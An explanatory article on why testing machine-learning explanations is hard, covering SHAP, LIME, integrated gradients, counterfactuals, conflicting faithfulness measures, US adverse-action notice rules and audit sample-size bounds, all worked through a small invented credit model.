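# Testing explainability in machine learning: why it takes so much effort and which methods exist

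## What an explanation of a model is

Machine learning fits a computer program to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. The fitted program, or model, takes inputs (its features) and returns an output such as a credit score, a diagnosis or the next word of a sentence. Medical expert systems of the 1970s could list the hand-written rules that had led to a diagnosis, but many of today's models have no such rules to list. They pass their features through thousands or billions of fitted numbers, and even their developers cannot tell from those numbers why a given input led to a given output. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to explain such models. An explanation here is information given to a person about why a model produced an output or how it behaves.

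A lender in the United States that turns down an applicant must by law state its principal reasons. The regulation cited in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) requires these to be "the actual reasons for denial", so reasons that merely sound right would not satisfy it. However, neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines what makes a reason a principal one.

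### The credit model

The worked examples all use one invented credit model. A lender records four yes/no factors about each applicant: high debt (D), missed payments (M), a short credit history (H) and frequent moves (F). Each factor counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score towards denial is

s = 3 · max(D, M) + H

where max(D, M) is the larger of the two values, so it equals 1 as soon as either factor is present. The lender denies the application when s exceeds 2. Frequent moves do not enter the formula at all; the lender collects the information and the model ignores it.

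Our applicant has all four factors, so her score s is 4 and she doesn't get the loan. The lender compares her with a reference applicant who has none of them, scores 0 and gets the loan. The table shows what happens when some of her factors are set to the reference value of 0.

| Factors set to 0 | Score s | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | denied |
| D | 4 | denied |
| M | 4 | denied |
| H | 3 | denied |
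| F | 4 | denied |
| D and M | 1 | approved |

Removing only the high debt or only the missed payments doesn't change the score, because the other keeps the maximum at 1. The score falls below the threshold only when both are removed.

Anyone who has the formula can work this out without help, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. When people cannot read a model, they need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers often choose an unreadable model unnecessarily. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors,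 but by her account a model of three if-then rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful features like these. She grants that deep networks bring large gains for images, and that readability is much harder to define there.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be verified, even for a model with a readable design. Their example is attention, the weights with which a language model mixes information from different words. Researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that view.

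### Feature attribution

The most common post-hoc explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to an output. It may appear as highlighted words in a text or as a heat map on an image. Methods differ a good deal in how they calculate these numbers.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In one demonstration, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject.

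The credit model has only sixteen possible inputs, so a LIME-style fit can use them all. If an input's weight halves with every factor that differs from our applicant's, the fitted coefficients are 1 for D, 1 for M, 1 for H and 0 for F. If all sixteen inputs have equal weight, the coefficients for D and M rise to 1.5 each. As the weights become increasingly concentrated on the applicant, both sink towards 0, because losing only one of the two makes no difference to her result. All of these are correct summaries of the same formula, but the coefficients depend on how the person running the method defines "close".

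Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the people who earned it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, use the picture of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's share is the average amount by which the profit rises when he joins, taken over all the groups he could join. For a model, the features are the employees. Let v(S) be the score when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference values. With n features, the share of feature i is

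φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction looks forbidding, but it has a simple meaning. Start from the reference applicant, switch the features to our applicant's values one at a time, note how much the score moves at each switch, and average over every possible order.

Four factors can be switched in 24 orders. In twelve of them D comes before M and adds 3; in the other twelve M has already raised the maximum and D adds nothing. The average is 1.5, and by symmetry M also gets 1.5. H adds 1 whenever its turn comes, and F never adds anything. The Shapley values are therefore

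D = 1.5, M = 1.5, H = 1, F = 0,

and they sum to 4, the whole difference between the two applicants. Lundberg and Lee, whose version of the method goes by the name SHAP, proved that no other additive attribution has three properties together: the numbers add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

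The proof does not define what it means for a feature to be absent, and Chen and colleagues find that the choice of reference, or baseline, heavily influences the result. Suppose the lender replaced its reference applicant with one who has a short history but no other factor. This new reference applicant scores 1 and is still creditworthy. H would now get 0 because the two applicants no longer differ in it, and short history would disappear from the explanation. A common alternative is to fill in absent features with values that are likely given the present ones. This divides the attribution among correlated features, including some that the model does not use. If people who move often also tend to have high debts, F would receive a positive number, and a letter based on it would give the applicant a reason that played no part in the model's decision.

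The choice of which output to explain also matters and is easy to overlook. Short history adds a point to the score but cannot change the decision, because the score is at least 3 with D or M present and at most 1 without either. Shapley values for the decision itself (1 for denied, 0 for approved) are 0.5 for D, 0.5 for M and 0 for the rest. Whether short history was an "actual reason" therefore depends on whether one asks about the score or the denial.

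For neural networks, explanations based on gradients take less computation. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and in a linear model it is the coefficient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show that the gradient can miss a feature's effect. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes none of the output to x, although only x raised it. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the change in the feature. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the baseline as an uninformative reference input, such as a black image, but Chen and colleagues caution that a neutral baseline may not exist.

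Integrated gradients can disagree with Shapley values even when both use the same baseline. For example, if a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. In the credit model, even if D and M could take values between 0 and 1, they would be equal all along the straight line from the reference to our applicant. The maximum has no single slope where D equals M, so the software's convention for ties would decide the attribution.

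### Explanations in other forms

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Usually one looks for the smallest such change, though Wachter and colleagues think that several different ones may help more, since some facts are easier to change than others. For our applicant, the smallest change is to remove D and M together. Removing only one of them would not change the decision, which the Shapley values don't show. The counterfactual also leaves out short history, so the two explanations differ even though both are correct.

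An explanation can also be a rule, such as "Deny if the applicant has high debt or missed payments", which reproduces every decision of the credit model. A rule list or small decision tree that stands in for a larger model is called a surrogate. It can match the larger model's outputs without reflecting how that model computes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in her data. A surrogate that uses race could mimic the predictions fairly well, and a judge who read it would wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

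Concept explanations replace raw features with properties that people have words for, such as stripes in a picture of a zebra. These methods typically extract the concepts from the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output, according to *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations. Accounts of internal mechanisms go further and try to identify the parts of the network that produce the output. In causal tracing, for example, researchers add noise to a language model's intermediate values until it no longer gives the right answer, then restore the clean values in one place at a time to see which restorations bring the answer back.

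Language models can also explain their answers in ordinary prose. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that write the explanation after the answer, before it, or together with it. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, but a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, could have. Developers introduced chain of thought to make answers more accurate, and its use as an explanation came later. Sun warns that a coherent chain of thought may still rationalise an answer that other factors determined.

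### Faithfulness and plausibility

These warnings and most of the testing literature rely on a distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, while plausibility is how right it looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. For example, a letter might tell our applicant that the lender refused her because she moves house often and her circumstances seem unstable. Many loan officers would find this plausible, but it is false because F plays no part in the score. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads an explanation of a reoffending prediction and believes that it reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

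They also count Lundberg and Lee among those who conflate the two properties, and the charge has some basis. To support SHAP, Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide winnings among three men in a story, where the amount won depended on the best score any of the men achieved. The answers agreed better with Shapley values than with rival methods. The participants knew the full rule, so their judgement carries some weight for that rule. When nobody understands a model, nobody can judge its explanations with that knowledge, and agreement with human opinion measures only plausibility.

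Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than its model loses information and will be wrong somewhere, so a search for counterexamples will always find one and shows little. They would rather determine for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use, which requires a way to measure faithfulness.

### What there is to test

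A lender that asks for a test of its explanations may want any of three things checked. The first is the explanation method, which means testing whether SHAP, with this reference applicant and this treatment of absent features, gives faithful attributions across the applications the lender receives. The second is a single explanation, for instance because our applicant disputes her letter. A method that does well on average can still fail in her case, and if the letter looks odd, people cannot tell by inspection whether the method or the model went wrong, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out.

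Or the lender may mean the effect on the people who receive the explanation, which has to be tested in a study with users. Numbers that are faithful to the model can still mislead these people. An applicant who reads that high debt counted 1.5, missed payments 1.5 and short history 1 may well pay off the debt, apply again and be refused again.

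## Stating an explainability claim so that a test can refute it

An explainability claim is testable only if whoever makes it specifies in advance which result would count against it. If a lender says only that its credit model is explainable, no test can prove it wrong. Suppose our applicant pays off her debt and the model refuses her again. The lender can reply that the letter listed only the main factors. If those factors turn out to be wrong, it can reply that the letter was at least easy to read.

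Engineers find such claims hard to write. For *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight practitioners at the truck maker Daimler Truck to think aloud while working out explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature, Active Side Guard Assist. They worked in three groups, each with a different technique. The practitioners first collected requirements by interview, brainstorming or task analysis, then wrote them up as structured sentences, use-case diagrams or graphs of competing goals. Finally, they tried to validate the result through user feedback, walkthroughs or a compliance check.

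The participants did not agree on what an explanation was. Their requirements were vague, overlapped with fairness and transparency, and often lacked acceptance criteria. During validation, they frequently discussed whether a requirement was clearly worded instead of whether the explanations helped anyone understand the system. Those who checked compliance struggled with abstract legal terms and had no lawyer to ask. Habiba and colleagues trace these difficulties to the first step, where nobody had settled what an explanation should provide and for whom. Their findings are preliminary and come from one company, and only one of the eight participants had seven or more years of experience with requirements work. No group started from precise requirements, so we cannot tell from the study how much precise requirements would have helped.

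### The parts of a testable claim

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) combines earlier definitions into one that includes several of the missing parts. It defines an explanation as information that helps a member of a target group understand something, in a given context and for a given goal. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger add that the information must be provably correct and must help measurably. They consider complete correctness achievable because the systems they have in mind, such as a smart coffee machine, are built from explicit models. Complete correctness can't be guaranteed for explanations of a credit model fitted to data, so a claim about them must also specify how much error is acceptable.

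For the credit model, a complete claim could look like this:

| Part | The lender's claim |
|---|---|
| Recipient | applicants whom the model denies |
| Purpose | to learn what kept them from approval, so that they can change or correct it |
| Assertion about the model | with all factors named in the letter set to 0 and the rest unchanged, the model would approve; if any one of the named factors kept its value, the model would still deny |
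| Cases | all denials in one quarter |
| Measure | the score s after each of these replacements |
| Threshold | s is at most 2 when all named factors are set to 0, and above 2 when any one of them keeps its value |
| Tolerated failures | 1 letter in 100 |

The second half of the assertion is there to prevent padding. Without it, a letter that listed all four factors would pass every time.

Suppose the lender names the factors with the largest positive Shapley values for the score, up to two per letter. Our applicant's letter lists high debt and missed payments, and it passes. Another applicant has high debt and a short history but no missed payments. Her Shapley values are 3 for D and 1 for H, so her letter lists both. But setting D alone to 0 lowers her score to 1, so her short history did not keep her from approval and the letter fails. The model denies twelve of the sixteen possible inputs,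 and four of those twelve letters fail. If such applicants make up more than 1% of the quarter's denials, the test has refuted the claim. If the lender calculates the Shapley values for the decision instead of the score, H gets 0 and all twelve letters pass.

With a larger model, the lender would have to check a random sample of letters. If about 300 letters had no failures, the lender could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000 letters without a failure. The claim covers only the relation between the letters and the model. Whether applicants can use the letters is a separate claim, which the lender would have to test with people.

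### Two measures with opposite results

The lender could try to avoid writing the assertion by promising "faithful" reasons and picking a published measure of faithfulness. Two widely used ones come from DeYoung and colleagues, who introduced them in 2020 for language models. Both apply to a rationale, which is a set R of features that the explanation singles out as important:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

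sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Here x is the input and s(x) is the model's score for the output in question. Removing features means deleting words in text, or setting factors to the reference value of 0 in the credit model. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important features should lower the score. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the important features alone should keep the score up.

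The table compares five possible letters to our applicant, whose score is 4.

| Reasons named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (high is better) | Score with only them | Sufficiency (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| F | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D and M | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D and H | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

If the letter has room for only one reason, short history (a drop of 1) ranks above high debt (a drop of 0) on comprehensiveness. High debt ranks first on sufficiency, because high debt alone loses only 1 point of the score and short history alone loses 3. High debt also has the same comprehensiveness as frequent moves, which the model does not use. The rankings also differ for letters with two reasons, where "high debt and missed payments" does better on comprehensiveness and "high debt and short history" does better on sufficiency.

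In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals also occur with a third measure, infidelity, which checks how well attribution numbers predict changes in the score. They construct a model with four yes/no features and three explanations of the same output, and each of the three measures ranks a different explanation first. In both their model and the credit model, adding a feature never lowers the score, so the reversals don't depend on an oddity of the model. If a lender chose its measure after seeing the results, it could choose one that supported whichever letter it had already sent.

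### What a faithfulness measure consists of

To find out where such measures part ways, Shanklin and colleagues write them all in one form:

Faith(e; x, s) = A [ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

In this formula, e is the explanation, x the input and s the score. Each draw ω from the distribution ν gives an altered input x′ to compare with x. The rule ℓ assigns a value to the model's response, based on the two scores s(x) and s(x′). The operation A, usually an average, combines these values into one number, and a larger number means a more faithful explanation. Shanklin and colleagues call the three choices ν, ℓ and A together a faithfulness specification.

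Comprehensiveness needs only one comparison, so no averaging is needed. The altered input x′ is the applicant without the named factors, and ℓ is s(x) − s(x′). For sufficiency, x′ is the applicant with only the named factors, and ℓ is s(x′) − s(x), with the sign reversed so that larger is better.

Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight published measures in this way. Some test whether attribution numbers match the changes in the score, some whether the score moves when the named features change, and the rest whether the named features are enough to maintain the score. Measures can share a rule and differ only in their comparisons. For example, a deletion curve uses the same rule as comprehensiveness but removes features step by step in order of importance. One of the eight replaces the average with a correlation, so it rewards attributions that rise and fall with the score changes even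 if their sizes are wrong.

They also impose conditions to keep the three choices separate. One may not select the comparisons after seeing the model's answers to them, and a better result on one comparison must never lower the total. Each reconstruction must rank all explanations exactly as the original measure does.

The lender's claim fits the same form. Its comparisons are the application with all named factors set to 0 and the versions with all but one of them set to 0. The rule gives 1 if the score lies on the asserted side of the threshold and 0 otherwise, and A takes the minimum, so the letter fails if any result is wrong. The formula covers only a single case, so the claim must also state the population of cases, the tolerated failure rate, the recipient and the purpose. The recipient and purpose are the lender's reasons for choosing this rule over another.

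### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight faithfulness measures they examine all apply one standard of accuracy, because each checks the explanation's claims against the model's scores on the input and its altered versions. For these measures, they reject the view that the reversals show faithfulness to be a contested concept, as fairness and privacy are. People who argue about fairness often hold rival views of what it is, so agreeing on the details of a case doesn't settle their dispute. A comparable dispute about faithfulness would be between someone who thinks that an explanation must follow the model's internal computation and someone who requires only that the score fall when the named features are removed.

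The measures conflict even without estimation error. Shanklin and colleagues recover the ranking of every measure exactly, and the rankings still differ. The credit model is a smaller example, since its table contains no estimates. Larger samples and better procedures therefore can't remove the conflict, as they should if the measures were imperfect instruments for a single quantity.

Their own explanation is that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate about something, and a list of factors alone does not specify what. "High debt" can mean that the score depends on the debt, which is false for our applicant as long as she also has missed payments. It can also mean that the debt is enough to cause a denial, which is true. A feature attribution is just as ambiguous, because readers can take it as a prediction of score changes, a ranking, or a selection of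 the top few features. People have to choose a meaning according to what they want the explanation for.

The argument against imperfect instruments is convincing. Measurement error also exists, and other researchers study how reliable the metrics are, but removing all the error would not settle the choice between D and H. The argument against a contested concept is weaker. The formula covers only measures that use a fixed model's scores on chosen inputs, which excludes tests that retrain the model. The eight measures therefore share a standard partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues selected them. They limit their conclusion accordingly, to feature attributions and rationales for prediction models. They also concede that some choices, such as the reference value for a removed feature, may belong to the specification in one setting and to the measurement procedure in another.

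### What the law settles for credit denials

If an explainability requirement is complete only once its purpose is stated, then a setting with written rules should narrow the choice. Shanklin and colleagues test this on adverse action notices, the denial letters that American lenders must send. The duty to give reasons dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details.

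The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, says that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A creditor that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and must include every one that was a principal reason. A letter that gave our applicant's frequent moves as a reason would therefore break the rule. The creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is acceptable if the system scores it. The bureau sets no fixed number of reasons, but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

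The bureau gives two example methods for selecting the reasons and accepts others that produce substantially similar results. A creditor can name the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants who just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Both methods assume a scorecard that awards points for each factor separately. The credit model awards points only for the larger of high debt and missed payments, so the lender cannot apply either method as it stands.

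Shanklin and colleagues find that the duty to give accurate reasons survived two recent changes in the surrounding law. In 2025, the CFPB withdrew its guidance on denials by complex algorithms. According to the CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, an April 2026 rule removed the "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (liability for practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group). That rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

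### A bank's procedure for choosing the reasons

Shanklin and colleagues take their industry example from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) start with a model that predicts the probability of default and a threshold above which an application is denied. They compare the denied applicant with an approved reference applicant by taking the difference between their scores, which are the logarithms of their odds of default. They then divide this difference among the factors by the Shapley calculation used for the credit model. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons for the denial.

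Nair and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated records of 50,000 customers with ten predictors and a denial threshold of 0.25. One denied applicant has a predicted default probability of 0.858. When the predictors are considered individually, accounts at least 30 days overdue receive 31.3% of the difference, the overdue amount 28.9% and the age of the credit record 26.5%. A letter with two reasons would therefore mention late payment twice. Because the measures of late payment are strongly correlated, Nair and colleagues combine them into one factor. That factor receives 75.7%, and credit age moves up to second place with 30.2%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because her balances count slightly in her favour. The combined share is close to the sum of its parts but not equal to it. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that this is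 true in general, so a lender cannot group factors and simply add up their shares from standard software.

Grouping makes the letter easier to read, but if a group for revolving credit receives a large share, the applicant still doesn't know whether her balance was too high or her limit too low. The shares add up exactly whichever reference applicant is used, so the exact sum doesn't show that the chosen one was suitable. Nair and colleagues compare some of the shares with the model's general importance scores, but they do not check whether changing the named factors would have reversed the denial.

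The bank's procedure nevertheless contains an implicit measure of faithfulness, which Shanklin and colleagues make explicit. To compute it, one sets various groups of factors to the reference values and records how far the score falls each time. A notice does well if the fall correlates strongly with the number of factors in the group that the notice names. If all candidate notices have the same length and the groups are weighted in a particular way, the bank's procedure selects the notice with the highest correlation.

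### Which choices remain open

Shanklin and colleagues think the setting justifies using a reference applicant near the approval threshold. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender denied the application when it could have approved it, and the bureau's first example uses applicants who just passed. Congress also intended the notices to educate applicants, who learn more from the standard they missed than from a profile far above it. The bank's procedure permits a reference near the threshold, but the demonstration uses a very low-risk applicant, whose predicted default probability is 0.016 against a threshold of 0.25.

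In the credit model, the approved applicant closest to the threshold is the alternative reference from earlier, whose only factor is a short history. If the lender uses her as the reference, letters based on the score pass its test for all twelve denied inputs. This supports their recommendation, at least for a model this small. The legal support is weaker than the practical support because the bureau's second example uses the average of all applicants, including those who failed.

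The law does not settle how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short history and high utilisation (the share of her credit limit she has used) together add 4 to her score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 each to history and utilisation, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either history or utilisation alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either late payments or inquiries would.

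Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails in the opposite case, where either of two factors is enough for a penalty. High debt and missed payments work this way in the credit model, so both would score zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no replacement rule. A lender that uses Shapley shares would have to argue that dividing responsibility matters more in a notice than pointing applicants to the most useful correction. The paper's analysis is conceptual and tests no real notices, and it leaves the choice of judging rule and aggregation for adverse action notices to later work.

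The lender's claim has the same gap. Suppose the applicant needs to lower her score by 3.5 to be approved. Three different letters would pass the test: one naming only her history, one naming only her utilisation, and one naming both late payments and inquiries. All three would be true, but if the lender has the wrong figure for her utilisation, only the letter naming utilisation would lead her to the error.

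## Why testing explanations takes so much effort

A lender can test a credit model's accuracy by running it on old applications and comparing its predictions with whether the borrowers repaid. Each case takes one run of the model. The repayment records cover every loan the lender made, but they don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Software testers call a source of correct results, such as these records, a test oracle.

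Most explanations have no oracle, meaning a known correct answer to check them against. The lender has no record of why the model refused our applicant, so it cannot directly compare her letter with the truth. The number of cases, the calculations for each case, the people who have to take part, and the need to start again when the model changes all add to the effort. How much each of these matters varies greatly between systems, and for some systems the whole test takes little effort.

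### The missing oracle

*A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the oracle problem as a situation in which a tester finds it extremely difficult or impossible to verify the result of a test. Explanations are hard to verify because the tester would have to know how the model reached its output, which is the information the explanation is meant to provide.

Reading the letters doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the lender wanted its model to rely on high debt and missed payments, but a mistake in the data may have led it to rely on frequent moves instead. There are four possibilities:

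| | The letter reflects the model | The letter does not reflect the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on debt and missed payments | names debt and missed payments | names frequent moves |
| Model relies on frequent moves | names frequent moves | names debt and missed payments |

A reviewer sees only the letter. If it gives frequent moves as the reason, she can't tell whether to repair the model or the explanation method. If it gives debt and missed payments, both may be working, or the model may be wrong and the explanation method may have failed to show it. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the same four cases for heat maps on images and conclude that a person who judges by appearances is right in only one of them. This is slightly harsh, because a reviewer who blamed the model for every odd letter would also be right whenever the odd letter was faithful, though only by luck.

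Testers of ordinary software who lack an oracle, meaning a way to know the correct output, sometimes compare two independent programs that do the same job. This works badly for explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When two methods disagree, the tester doesn't know which one is wrong, and both may be right because they may answer different questions.

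Metamorphic testing is a partial substitute. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should, without knowing the correct output for either input. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) applies this to language models' explanations for bug fixes and looks for contradictions in the models' responses.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) apply it to feature attributions in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. Under one of their five rules, shifting the feature with the highest attribution must change the prediction more than shifting the feature with the lowest by the same amount. They tested SHAP and LIME on 16 models that predict California house prices and 27 that predict the quality of red wines. For the houses, each method broke the rule in 6% of cases. For the wines, whose chemical features are correlated,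 SHAP broke it in 26% and LIME in 20%. Under another rule, shifting a feature that a method rates as unimportant must not change the prediction or the explanation by more than a set tolerance. On average, 26% to 33% of these features broke that rule.

Spieker and colleagues caution that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explanation method has failed. In the credit model, high debt has a Shapley value of 1.5 and frequent moves have a value of 0, so under the rule, removing high debt should change our applicant's score more than removing frequent moves. But removing either one alone doesn't change the score, so the correct values break the rule. At the rates for the wine data, a sample of 300 letters would produce 60 to 78 violations, and someone would have to investigate each of them to find the real errors.

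### Explanations that cover only a small region

An auditor from outside the company faces a further difficulty if the company keeps its model secret, because she cannot run the model on cases of her own. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyzes mathematically how many cases she needs to find out whether the explanations are made up, assuming she receives a random sample of cases with the model's decision and the company's explanation for each.

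An explanation in this framework has two parts, a region around the case and a simple rule that should reproduce the model's decisions inside the region. In an anchor explanation, for example, the region is a box such as "income below £30,000 and at least two missed payments", and the rule is a single decision, such as "deny". Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat LIME and gradient methods as linear rules that hold in a small ball around the case. They then define three quantities:

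local loss = share of the cases in a region on which the rule and the model disagree

explainability loss = share of all cases whose local loss is at least γ

locality λ = share of all cases that fall in the smallest region

The auditor chooses the threshold γ, say 10%, and tries to estimate the explainability loss, which requires other sampled applicants inside the regions. A sample of 1,000 will include about ten applicants from a region that contains 1% of all applicants. But if a region contains only one applicant in a million, the sample will almost certainly include nobody from it except the applicant whose letter she is checking. The company could then have written any rule that gives the right decision for this one applicant.

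Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no auditing procedure can avoid this in general. For every procedure there is a model, with explanations of locality λ, on which the estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third if the number of cases is no more than

n = c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1 and the required number of cases grows roughly as 1/λ. Combining many rough estimates, each based on a few cases from one region, does not always give a good estimate. The proof uses models for which a few cases from a region contain no information about the quality of the explanation.

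They also describe a procedure that works. It splits the sample in two and uses one half to check the explanations in the other. Apart from logarithmic factors, it needs

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

cases, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two tolerances. This also grows as 1/λ, so the size of the regions largely determines whether an audit is feasible.

To show how small the regions can be, they construct a dataset with d features whose cases lie on three nested spheres. The model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other class. If a linear rule is used to explain a case on the outer sphere within a ball around it, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all cases. This limit is 1 case in 81 with 5 features and 1 in 19,683 with 10. With 20 features it is about 1 in 1.16 billion, so a lender with 100,000 applications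 a year would wait on average more than 11,000 years for another applicant in the region.

The lower bound describes the worst case, and real data need not look like this. Its proof assumes that at least one feature varies continuously, so it doesn't apply to the credit model, which has only sixteen possible inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider anchors auditable for tabular data with few features. Their definitions don't cover Shapley methods, because a Shapley value comes with neither a region nor a local rule. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a lender whose letters rely on SHAP.

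An auditor with access to the model can avoid the bound by creating cases in the region instead of waiting for them to occur, but the cases have to be realistic. *Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of estimating the average label in the neighbourhood of each case. This covers anchors, where the local loss is the share of cases in the region with the opposite label. The problem is easy when every neighbourhood is the whole dataset and hard when there are many small, separate neighbourhoods. It can be unsolvable even for someone who knows the model exactly, because the average also depends on which cases occur in practice.

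The auditor also cannot save work by checking one explanation and extending the result to similar cases. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the functions that the model could be, given what the auditor already knows and the output for the case. An explanation counts as informative here if it makes this set less complex, where complexity means roughly how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. Without further assumptions, a gradient is not informative about a differentiable model, and SHAP values and anchors are not informative about a decision tree. SHAP values and anchors do become informative if the tree is shallow. The developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds for all inputs near the case, but then someone has to test the guarantee.

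### The cost of exact values

A tester with full access can sometimes calculate the correct explanation and use it as the oracle. If the lender claims that its letters contain Shapley values, she can compare them with the exact values. This would show whether the software calculates Shapley values correctly, but not whether the letters are useful or pass the lender's test from the previous section.

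The calculation requires the score for every set of factors. The four factors of the credit model form 16 sets, and each additional factor doubles the number. A model with 20 factors has 2^20 = 1,048,576 sets, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 factors. If the lender compares the applicant with 100 reference applicants instead of one, each score is an average over 100 runs, and a single letter takes about 105 million runs of the 20-factor model.

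Despite these figures, exact Shapley values can be computed quickly when there are few features. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on public datasets and timed the computation on one graphics processor with 100 reference cases. For a German credit dataset with 20 features, going through every set of features took a median of 9 seconds per applicant. Larger problems exhausted the processor's memory. Even with unlimited memory, at the same speed, 30 features would take about two and a half hours per applicant, and 40 features would take more than three months.

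Boetius and colleagues' algorithm handles many feature sets at once. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the model's output for a whole group of sets, and splits the group if the bounds are too far apart. If the network behaves linearly within a group, the bounds are equal and the group needs no further splitting. The algorithm found exact values for problems with up to 25 features, taking 316 seconds for the largest of these problems. For one dataset with 60 features, it determined the values to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds, but did not reach 1% within the ten-minute limit. It found no tight bounds for three other datasets with fewer than 60 features.

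Most people estimate Shapley values from a random sample of feature sets or orders. If they sample orders, the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the sample size, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. An estimate takes little computation, but a tester who uses it as an oracle has to allow for its error before attributing a discrepancy to the lender's software.

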